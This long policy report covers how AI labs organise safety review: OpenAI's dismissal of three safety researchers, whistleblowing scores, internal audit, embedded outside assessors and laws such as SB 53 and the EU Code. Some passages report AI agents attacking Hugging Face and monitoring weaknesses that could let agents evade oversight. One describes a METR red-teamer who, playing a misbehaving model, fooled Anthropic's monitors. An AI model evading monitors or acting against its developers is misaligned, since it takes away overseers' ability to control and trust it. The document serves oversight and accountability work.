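They published the letter on 8 October, addressing it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. They denied leaking to The Information and said its article had undermined their work. They also mentioned rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never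 put that allegation to them.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter. The company denied dismissing the three, or anyone else, for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter on outside assessment and monitoring. In an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that the three had broken its policies more than once. It later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's email access was not itself the problem, but did not explain what was.

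In a letter on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

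### Why OpenAI dismissed them

Outsiders can't establish why OpenAI fired the three researchers, because the company has not disclosed which information they allegedly mishandled or who received it. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sharply criticises the company but accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for silence.

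Some evidence suggests the official reasons were a pretext. All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the speed of AI development. Korbak had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express (2026).

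Other evidence suggests that the stated reason for the dismissals was not a pretext. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and no mass dismissal followed. The security team also questioned other people in the leak investigation. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but in November the company chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors, as thezvi reported. By then, however, dropping METR would have looked very bad for OpenAI.

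A third possibility is that the three broke a rule that OpenAI had rarely enforced before the leak alarmed it. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing during their work, whereas OpenAI called its policies clear. Both could be true if the written rules were strict but loosely applied. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni partly hoped for an innocent explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" and lack of sleep.

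The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who also messaged outsiders on Signal, or opened someone else's email by mistake, but had never criticised the company. If OpenAI only reprimanded those employees, the three would have a strong case.

The dismissals also resemble those of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only sent a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers. He believed the real reasons for his firing included a memo he had sent to directors about weak security, but OpenAI denied this.

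Four of these five people worked on safety when OpenAI dismissed them, and Izmailov had recently moved from safety to reasoning research. This looks suspicious, but safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to break rules about sharing information.

### The effect on colleagues

A justified dismissal can frighten colleagues as much as an unjustified one if they don't know what the person did. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on".

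Korbak and Wang are in a dispute with the company, so their reports need support from someone else. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. OpenAI could run one and publish the result. thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case, but their silence could reflect fear, legal advice or agreement with the company.

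Even a moderate loss of confidence could matter if few people know about a danger. Suppose each person who notices a problem has a 30% chance of reporting it, and a dismissal lowers that to 10%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it changes as follows:

| People who notice the problem | Before the dismissal | After the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
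| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 88% |

Someone will probably still raise a flaw that twenty people can see, but a subtle problem in one specialist's experiment will probably go unmentioned. Safety reviewers exist largely to find such subtle problems.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three cases by publishing the rules the letter asked for on contact with outsiders. Its November assessment programme pre-approves some employees to speak to assessors, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

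### The case for secrecy

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks that autumn. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer for hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. Former employees told the newspaper that the company's controls had been lax for years and that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects.

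A stolen design could help a rival or a foreign government build a powerful model without the safeguards. Leaks also damage trust inside a company. If engineers expect a frank remark about a model's weaknesses to reach the press, they may stop making them to reviewers. Balesni was trying to persuade competing companies to accept a common limit, and the three researchers say the leak to The Information made that harder.

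Other labs also protect secrets such as model architectures. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR access similar to an employee's, it told staff to share information with METR but excluded architectures because they might leak.

A lab can reasonably dismiss a safety researcher who gives away its designs, but it doesn't need vague rules to protect them. A reviewer can follow a strict written rule and still disagree with her superiors. If she has to guess what the rule is, her safest course is to talk to nobody.

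### Channels for raising concerns

Labs also offer official ways to report a problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, from 0 to 10. It did not grade Microsoft. These are the scores for the five other labs:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
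| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three companies' overall scores are too close to rank meaningfully, but their policies have different gaps. Anthropic lets people who report concerns stay anonymous while exchanging messages with investigators, and OpenAI got no points for this. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic got no points for any of these. Google scored well for protecting people who go to the press after other routes fail, but its policy isn't public, so the score depends partly on its own answers to a survey.

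Meta is developing a channel for reports about catastrophic risk, and all of them will eventually reach its chief AI officer, among others. That would include any report from an employee who thinks the officer is rushing a model.

None of the five got any points for publishing figures on how well its system works, or for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation. The later months matter most because a careful manager won't dismiss someone soon after she complains.

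The institute collected its evidence before 3 June 2026, so the scores don't reflect the October dismissals. One score is still relevant to them. For protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, OpenAI got zero, while Anthropic and Google each got ten. A company also gets zero if the institute finds no information, so OpenAI may offer protection that it hasn't described.

Even a whistleblowing policy with a perfect score might not have helped Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because these policies, like the whistleblower laws that now cover some AI employees, protect people who report a violation or a serious danger. Most disagreement in safety review is more ordinary. For example, a researcher might argue that an auditor needs more data, or circulate a proposal that managers dislike, and neither is clearly such a report.

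### Removal only for cause

Tenured academics have protection that doesn't depend on filing a report. Under principles that American universities and professors agreed on in 1940, a university should dismiss a tenured professor only for adequate cause, such as incompetence or misconduct, or in a genuine financial emergency. It shouldn't dismiss one because a dean dislikes their conclusions. Before dismissing a professor for cause, it should state the charges in writing and hold a hearing that includes other academics. Professors have to earn this protection during a trial period of up to seven years.

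Some public officials have similar protection. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also earns its own income, so politicians can't punish it by cutting its budget. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes copying these features inside labs. At OpenAI, the board would ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and the Preparedness team, their members would be protected against removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company grew.

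Caputo admits this would add friction and take resources from products that could do a lot of good. Even a legal protection needs someone to enforce it. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without claiming they had done anything wrong, although a statute allowed removal only for cause.

Lifelong tenure would suit a lab poorly because testing methods change within months, and a lab shouldn't have to keep a reviewer who no longer understands its models. A fixed term of perhaps four years would avoid most of this problem, provided the reviewer kept earning her shares during any dispute. She would also need substantive work, because a manager who can't dismiss her could still give her nothing important to review.

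Under such a rule, OpenAI could have suspended the three researchers' access as soon as it suspected a leak. It would then have had to write down what each had done, hear their answers, and convince someone outside their chain of command, such as the SSC. A confidential hearing could have protected the company's secrets. If the evidence was strong, the three would have lost their jobs a few weeks later, after someone without a stake in the dispute had checked it.

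The harder problem is deciding whom to protect. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did safety research and prepared evidence, so a rule limited to the two groups Caputo names might not have protected them. A rule for everyone who does safety research would cover far more people, but it would give managers a reason to classify fewer employees as safety researchers.

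## Internal auditors and outside assessors

Safety reviewers judge models, but someone also has to check the reviewers' work, including whether the tests ran as described and whether managers followed the safety framework. Banks and listed companies have internal auditors for this. AI labs have relied more on outside assessors, whom they invite in on terms that vary a lot.

### Internal audit, step by step

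Internal audit is a company function that checks whether controls work as claimed and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier lab could build one. It reports little evidence, as of December 2025, that anyone was checking a lab's governance as a whole. But outside testers examined particular models, and labs obtained security certificates for particular systems.

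The board approves a charter that defines what the internal auditors may examine. It also approves the appointment of the chief audit executive, who leads them. Under the profession's standards, managers can't dismiss her without the board's consent.

She then ranks the lab's risks by likelihood and severity and works out how each could happen. For example, a criminal could use the lab's model for a large cyberattack only if the lab underestimated the model's hacking ability or released it anyway, the filters let his requests through, and the monitors and the response team failed to stop him in time. Her staff can audit each of these controls.

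The annual audit plan goes to the board or its risk committee for approval. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, the auditors spend 100 working days auditing the tests for hacking ability, 100 on the filters and 80 on incident response. These three audits alone are more than a year's work for one person.

Internal auditors check whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and whether it works in practice. They can often judge the design by reading the written procedure, but to see what happens in practice they need logs, interviews and records of past incidents. For example, if the procedure tells responders to report strange behaviour by AI agents to the head of safety, the auditors can pick twenty past alerts and ask her how many she heard about. An audit like this at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have revealed that responders had no clear rule about reporting agents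 that were working together.

The audit report goes to management and the board. Each finding has a severity rating, a recommendation, a reply from management, a named person responsible and a deadline. In one of the paper's examples, a lab deletes records of misuse before anyone investigates it, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for instance 90 days. They close the finding only when they have evidence that the lab has made the change.

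### What internal auditors can and can't assure

Internal auditors could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for releases that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved objection, and for occasions when the safety framework changed a decision. Auditors can also use a cryptographic check to verify that the model a lab released is the one it tested. Such a check could have shown in an afternoon whether OpenAI tested the same versions it released in 2025, though the auditor would have needed an expert to judge whether a small difference mattered.

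Findings about governance tend to stay valid longest because decision rights usually change less often than models do, while findings about a model's filters go out of date quickly as attackers discover new tricks. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that a major frontier model comes out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between two audits. Even a rapid review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, much longer than OpenAI's testers reportedly had for GPT-4o or o3.

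Internal auditors' main weakness is a lack of technical skill. They can confirm that a lab ran the biology test it promised, but they are much less able to judge whether a model that does badly on the test is harmless. Few people can judge this, and many of those inside a lab helped design the tests. If the audit department hires them, they may end up checking their own work, so they should first spend some time away from it. Without them, auditors may approve a process that is well documented but doesn't work. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, but hackers got in through a known software flaw it hadn't fixed.

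Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a permanent chief audit executive decides what to audit and brings in outside specialists for the technical work, but can keep the most sensitive material to herself. A lab could also start with outsiders and hire its own staff later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

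An internal auditor can be fairly independent even though the lab pays her. She reports her findings directly to the board, and her salary needn't depend on launches. She doesn't approve or block releases, so a manager in a hurry gains less by pressuring her than by pressuring a safety reviewer. She can also examine confidential material that the lab wouldn't show an outside assessor, and she doesn't need an invitation to do so.

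An internal auditor is hardly more independent than the board she reports to. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could replace any director who backed her against him. If she earned shares, she too would profit from a successful launch. The best reason for a lab to let in outside assessors as well is that the public may not believe even an honest internal auditor, especially if her reports stay confidential.

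### The terms of an outside assessment

Outside assessors rely on the lab for access, though not for promotion, and they usually hope to be given access again. Their contracts determine how much this affects their independence.

| Term | Lab keeps control | Assessor has more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Managers choose the organisation and approve each person | A board committee or public body chooses |
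| Payment | The lab pays and can end the work | Donors, taxpayers or a shared fund pay |
| Scope | The lab sets the questions | The assessor can follow the evidence |
| Access | The lab picks the documents | The assessor searches the records herself |
| Contact with staff | Only people on an approved list | Anyone, in confidence |
| Publication | The lab decides what appears | The lab can remove only genuine secrets |
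| Redactions | The assessor can't mention them | She can explain whether they matter |
| Conflicts of interest | She also sells services to the lab | She has no other business with it |

An assessor can be financially independent of a lab but still depend on it for access. The testing organisation METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and in August 2026 it announced funding commitments of around $71 million. It can therefore risk displeasing a lab, but it still needs the lab's permission to study an unreleased model.

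OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government institutes test its models under voluntary agreements. In July 2025 CAISI, the American institute, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, then built an attack that worked about half the time. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't need OpenAI's money, but OpenAI could end the agreements.

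Rival companies have also tested each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. A competitor has little reason to overlook a fault, but it is also unlikely to be shown anything secret, and the two companies tested only models that were already public.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

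METR and Redwood Research piloted much deeper access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents for misbehaviour. The pilot began the day after OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it was separate from the investigation of that attack.

According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the METR and Redwood researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or get round security limits. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all those affecting its working safeguards.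 METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, a step an internal auditor would have to take before closing the finding.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work had ended. The two organisations had agreed to publish no more than that and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose the redactions on their own, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a few file names or an important finding.

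There was a decent reason to keep the details private, since a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help attackers, and a future model might learn about them from its training data. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said they had not meant the pilot to give the public a full picture of the system. But the need for privacy doesn't justify hiding that something was redacted, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

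It helps readers to know when a redaction affected an assessor's conclusions. Suppose assessors find a serious problem in 40 of 100 assessments, and the lab removes it from half of those 40 reports. Readers then see 80 reports without a serious problem, but a quarter of them, 20 reports, originally included one. If assessors may state that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers know which 20 reports to distrust, and the lab doesn't have to reveal any secrets. Wijk and colleagues were able to include such a statement in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

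### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, a month after the pilot ended, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

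The four have different questions to answer, which thezvi quotes at length from OpenAI's announcement:

| Assessor | What it studies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; approved staff only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
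| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that models don't show such behaviour under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. The team's four months amount to roughly 100 person-weeks of work, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot.

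METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one run. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

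The limits on staff interviews attracted the most criticism. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI before explaining it to anyone outside the company. She would also remember that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers six weeks before it signed these agreements.

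Under an attestation rule, Apollo can't publish information from its interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and Apollo's right to disclose refusals makes it awkward for OpenAI to refuse often. The rule works badly for facts that don't show up in the records, such as a manager's hint that a certain test could wait.

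Critics mostly object that assessors' access does not resemble an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, watched outsiders negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He recalls asking colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already made a public promise, and getting no good answer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright,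 but the terms the article cites come largely from the assessors.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

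Both sides have a point. The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is far more than outsiders usually get. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that testers of its o3 model had received early versions and the final candidates for release. But Altman promised access like an employee's, not just more access than before, and an employee can informally ask colleagues they don't know what went wrong last week.

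None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, and this may be the most important gap. Transluce comes closest, because a planned second visit of about eight weeks in early 2027 would cover how test results influence release decisions. An internal auditor could check compliance more cheaply than any of the four, since the work relies more on interviews and documents than on rare technical skill.

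### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A few months before OpenAI's summer pilot, Anthropic tried a similar exercise. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but had planned the tricks in private notes. Monitors can often read a model's reasoning, and if they had been able to read these notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

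The terms of publication were also much like those at OpenAI. The website 4o4 AI reports that Anthropic got the whole 26-page report and that only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted copy. As inside a lab, secrecy prevented most of the researcher's colleagues from checking the work.

METR has had much more freedom in reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR mainly examines the argument and does not repeat all the tests behind it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. It also answered questions in writing, in interviews and through a checklist of assumptions, so that METR could identify where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*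 (2026), covered Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument, which gave readers who can't see the missing passages an opinion from someone who has.

In the spring of 2026, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the evidence in Anthropic's risk report adequately supported this conclusion. It maintained that verdict in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

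METR kept its access after the criticism. In October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and the November review led to new calls for regulation. Anthropic also promised METR near-employee access in October. That goes further than OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which give Apollo a list of people it may talk to, but few results from METR's near-employee access are public so far.

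METR's verdict had no formal power over Anthropic, however, and Anthropic's management seems to have arranged the reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A review that the trustees commissioned would go to people who can change the board.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided which non-public information the public report could contain. METR intends to repeat the exercise at intervals that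 don't depend on releases, so the assessors won't have to work to a launch date. With four companies taking part, a refusal is also more conspicuous. xAI did not take part, and there is no public sign that it has let assessors work inside the company.

### Deep access or a free hand to publish

In these cases, the assessors who saw the most sensitive systems published the least. METR could publish a full, critical review of a document that Anthropic had written for the public, but only short accounts of the weeks it spent testing monitors. A lab that expects assessors to publish every detail will show them less, and an assessor who insists on full publication may never see the monitoring system.

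The labs' caution about outside evaluators is partly justified. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An organisation that holds the secrets of four competing labs is also an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

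A lab could ease the conflict by having assessors write for two audiences. The complete report would go to people who can act on it but don't run the lab, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees. The public version would contain the conclusions, the open questions and a statement on whether redactions mattered. Apollo's terms already allow most of the public version. The published accounts mention only OpenAI as a recipient of the pilot's 61 pages, which a committee with few or no staff would struggle to use.

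Assessors may also be lenient toward a company that pays them, a problem with a long history in financial auditing. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that concealed large debts. Under rules Congress passed in 2002, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor instead of the managers doing so, the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the lead partner must change every five years. Companies still pay their auditors, and critics think this makes the auditors too lenient.

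An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid greatly affects the accuracy of their reports. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants and, for a random half of them, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of payment alone is unknown. A judgement about whether an AI model would deceive its developers is also much harder to repeat than a pollution measurement.

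By these standards, the weakest point of OpenAI's November programme is that the company chose its own assessors. Goodfire's independence is especially open to question because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which thezvi compares to contract work, and because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, so it isn't desperate for OpenAI's approval. METR has a looser tie to OpenAI through Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation METR grew out of and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

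Rotation would be hard to copy because so few organisations can do this work. METR has assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within a single year. This gives it some bargaining power, since a lab that dropped METR would struggle to replace it and would have to explain the decision. However, if METR's methods miss some kind of danger, they may miss it at all four companies.

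## What the law requires

Outside assessors work inside a lab only on terms the lab has accepted, and until recently labs had about as much freedom in organising their own safety reviewers. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit that freedom. A law can require a lab to have a particular structure, such as a risk officer who doesn't also run research. It can also require the lab to publish whatever structure it has chosen, and penalise it for breaking its own published rules. A lab whose reviewers all report to the head of product could still meet these last two requirements if it described the arrangement accurately and kept to it.

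| Text | Must have a particular structure | Must publish its arrangements | Must follow them | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the Code of Practice | Yes, in outline | A summary, where necessary | Yes | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Only an anonymous reporting channel | Yes | Yes | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
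| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not legally required | No legal duty | No legal duty | September 2026 | None |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the European law. The Californian maximum is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of that company's revenue.

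### The European code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. A signatory that breaks the Code loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act, although breaking the Code is not an offence in itself.

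The safety chapter goes further into a lab's internal organisation than the American laws do. It sets out four responsibilities and suggests who should hold them:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products.
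- An internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the system works and reports to the overseeing body.

A company that divides the work this way is presumed to comply, but it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, a post it created in July 2026, could not be the monitoring executive under this model. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but it has not published how it divides the work.

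The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for risk staff to make unbiased assessments, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Qualified independent evaluators must test a new model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

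The weak point may be which part of the company has the duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. The page on responsibilities mentions legal and compliance reviews but no risk officer or internal auditor. The Irish directors can presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they have no obvious authority over a training run in San Francisco.

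### The state laws

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside assessors, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff apply the framework.

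The law sets no standard for most of these practices. A lab could lawfully describe a process in which the chief executive decides alone after reading a two-page summary. It can also change its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. But a lab breaks the law if it ignores a rule it has published or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

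New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to supervise developers.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would add a check that the other two lack. A lab can promise in its framework to give every model a second review, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the second reviewer did the work. The audits' independence will depend partly on who picks the auditor, as it did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

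California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and let people report auditors' misconduct. An early version of the state's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' risk controls, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Later versions of either bill may differ. The defence could reward labs for inviting scrutiny, but it could also lead them to treat the certificate as the goal. For a lab's own reviewer, finding a danger outside the certifier's checklist would then threaten the lab's legal protection as well as its launch date.

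### Whom a reviewer may tell

California already protected employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or a superior. SB 53 extends protection to safety staff who report a danger even if no law has been broken. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most safety reviewers should qualify, but an engineer in another department who notices the same danger might not.

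The danger must be specific and substantial, and stem from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The reviewer may report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. Journalists and organisations such as METR are not on the list.

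If a lab punishes someone who made a report, she only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

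This shift in the burden of proof could matter a lot in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company has kept its evidence private. But Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni would first have to show they had made a protected report. Korbak's conversations with METR would not count, and his internal argument for giving METR more access would count only if it disclosed a danger of the kind the law covers or a violation of the law.

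The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They also protect someone who goes to the press under certain conditions, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

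### A promise to the president

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, that is more structure than SB 53 requires. But the Accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", that does not give anyone a right to sue.

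If a manager cancels an audit, the reviewer can point out that the company made a promise to the president under the Accord, and the embarrassment may save the audit. Under SB 53, she could tell the company's lawyers that the cancellation broke a published rule and exposed the company to a fine. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that could give the Accord's promises the same legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic support a pending bill, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

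### When promises become enforceable

A legal duty changes what a reviewer has to argue. Suppose a lab's framework requires outside experts to test every model with advanced biological abilities, and the head of research wants to skip the test for one model. Without a law, the reviewer has to persuade him that the test is worth the three weeks it takes. Under SB 53, she can refuse to sign a record stating that the lab followed its framework, and the legal department has a strong reason to back her.

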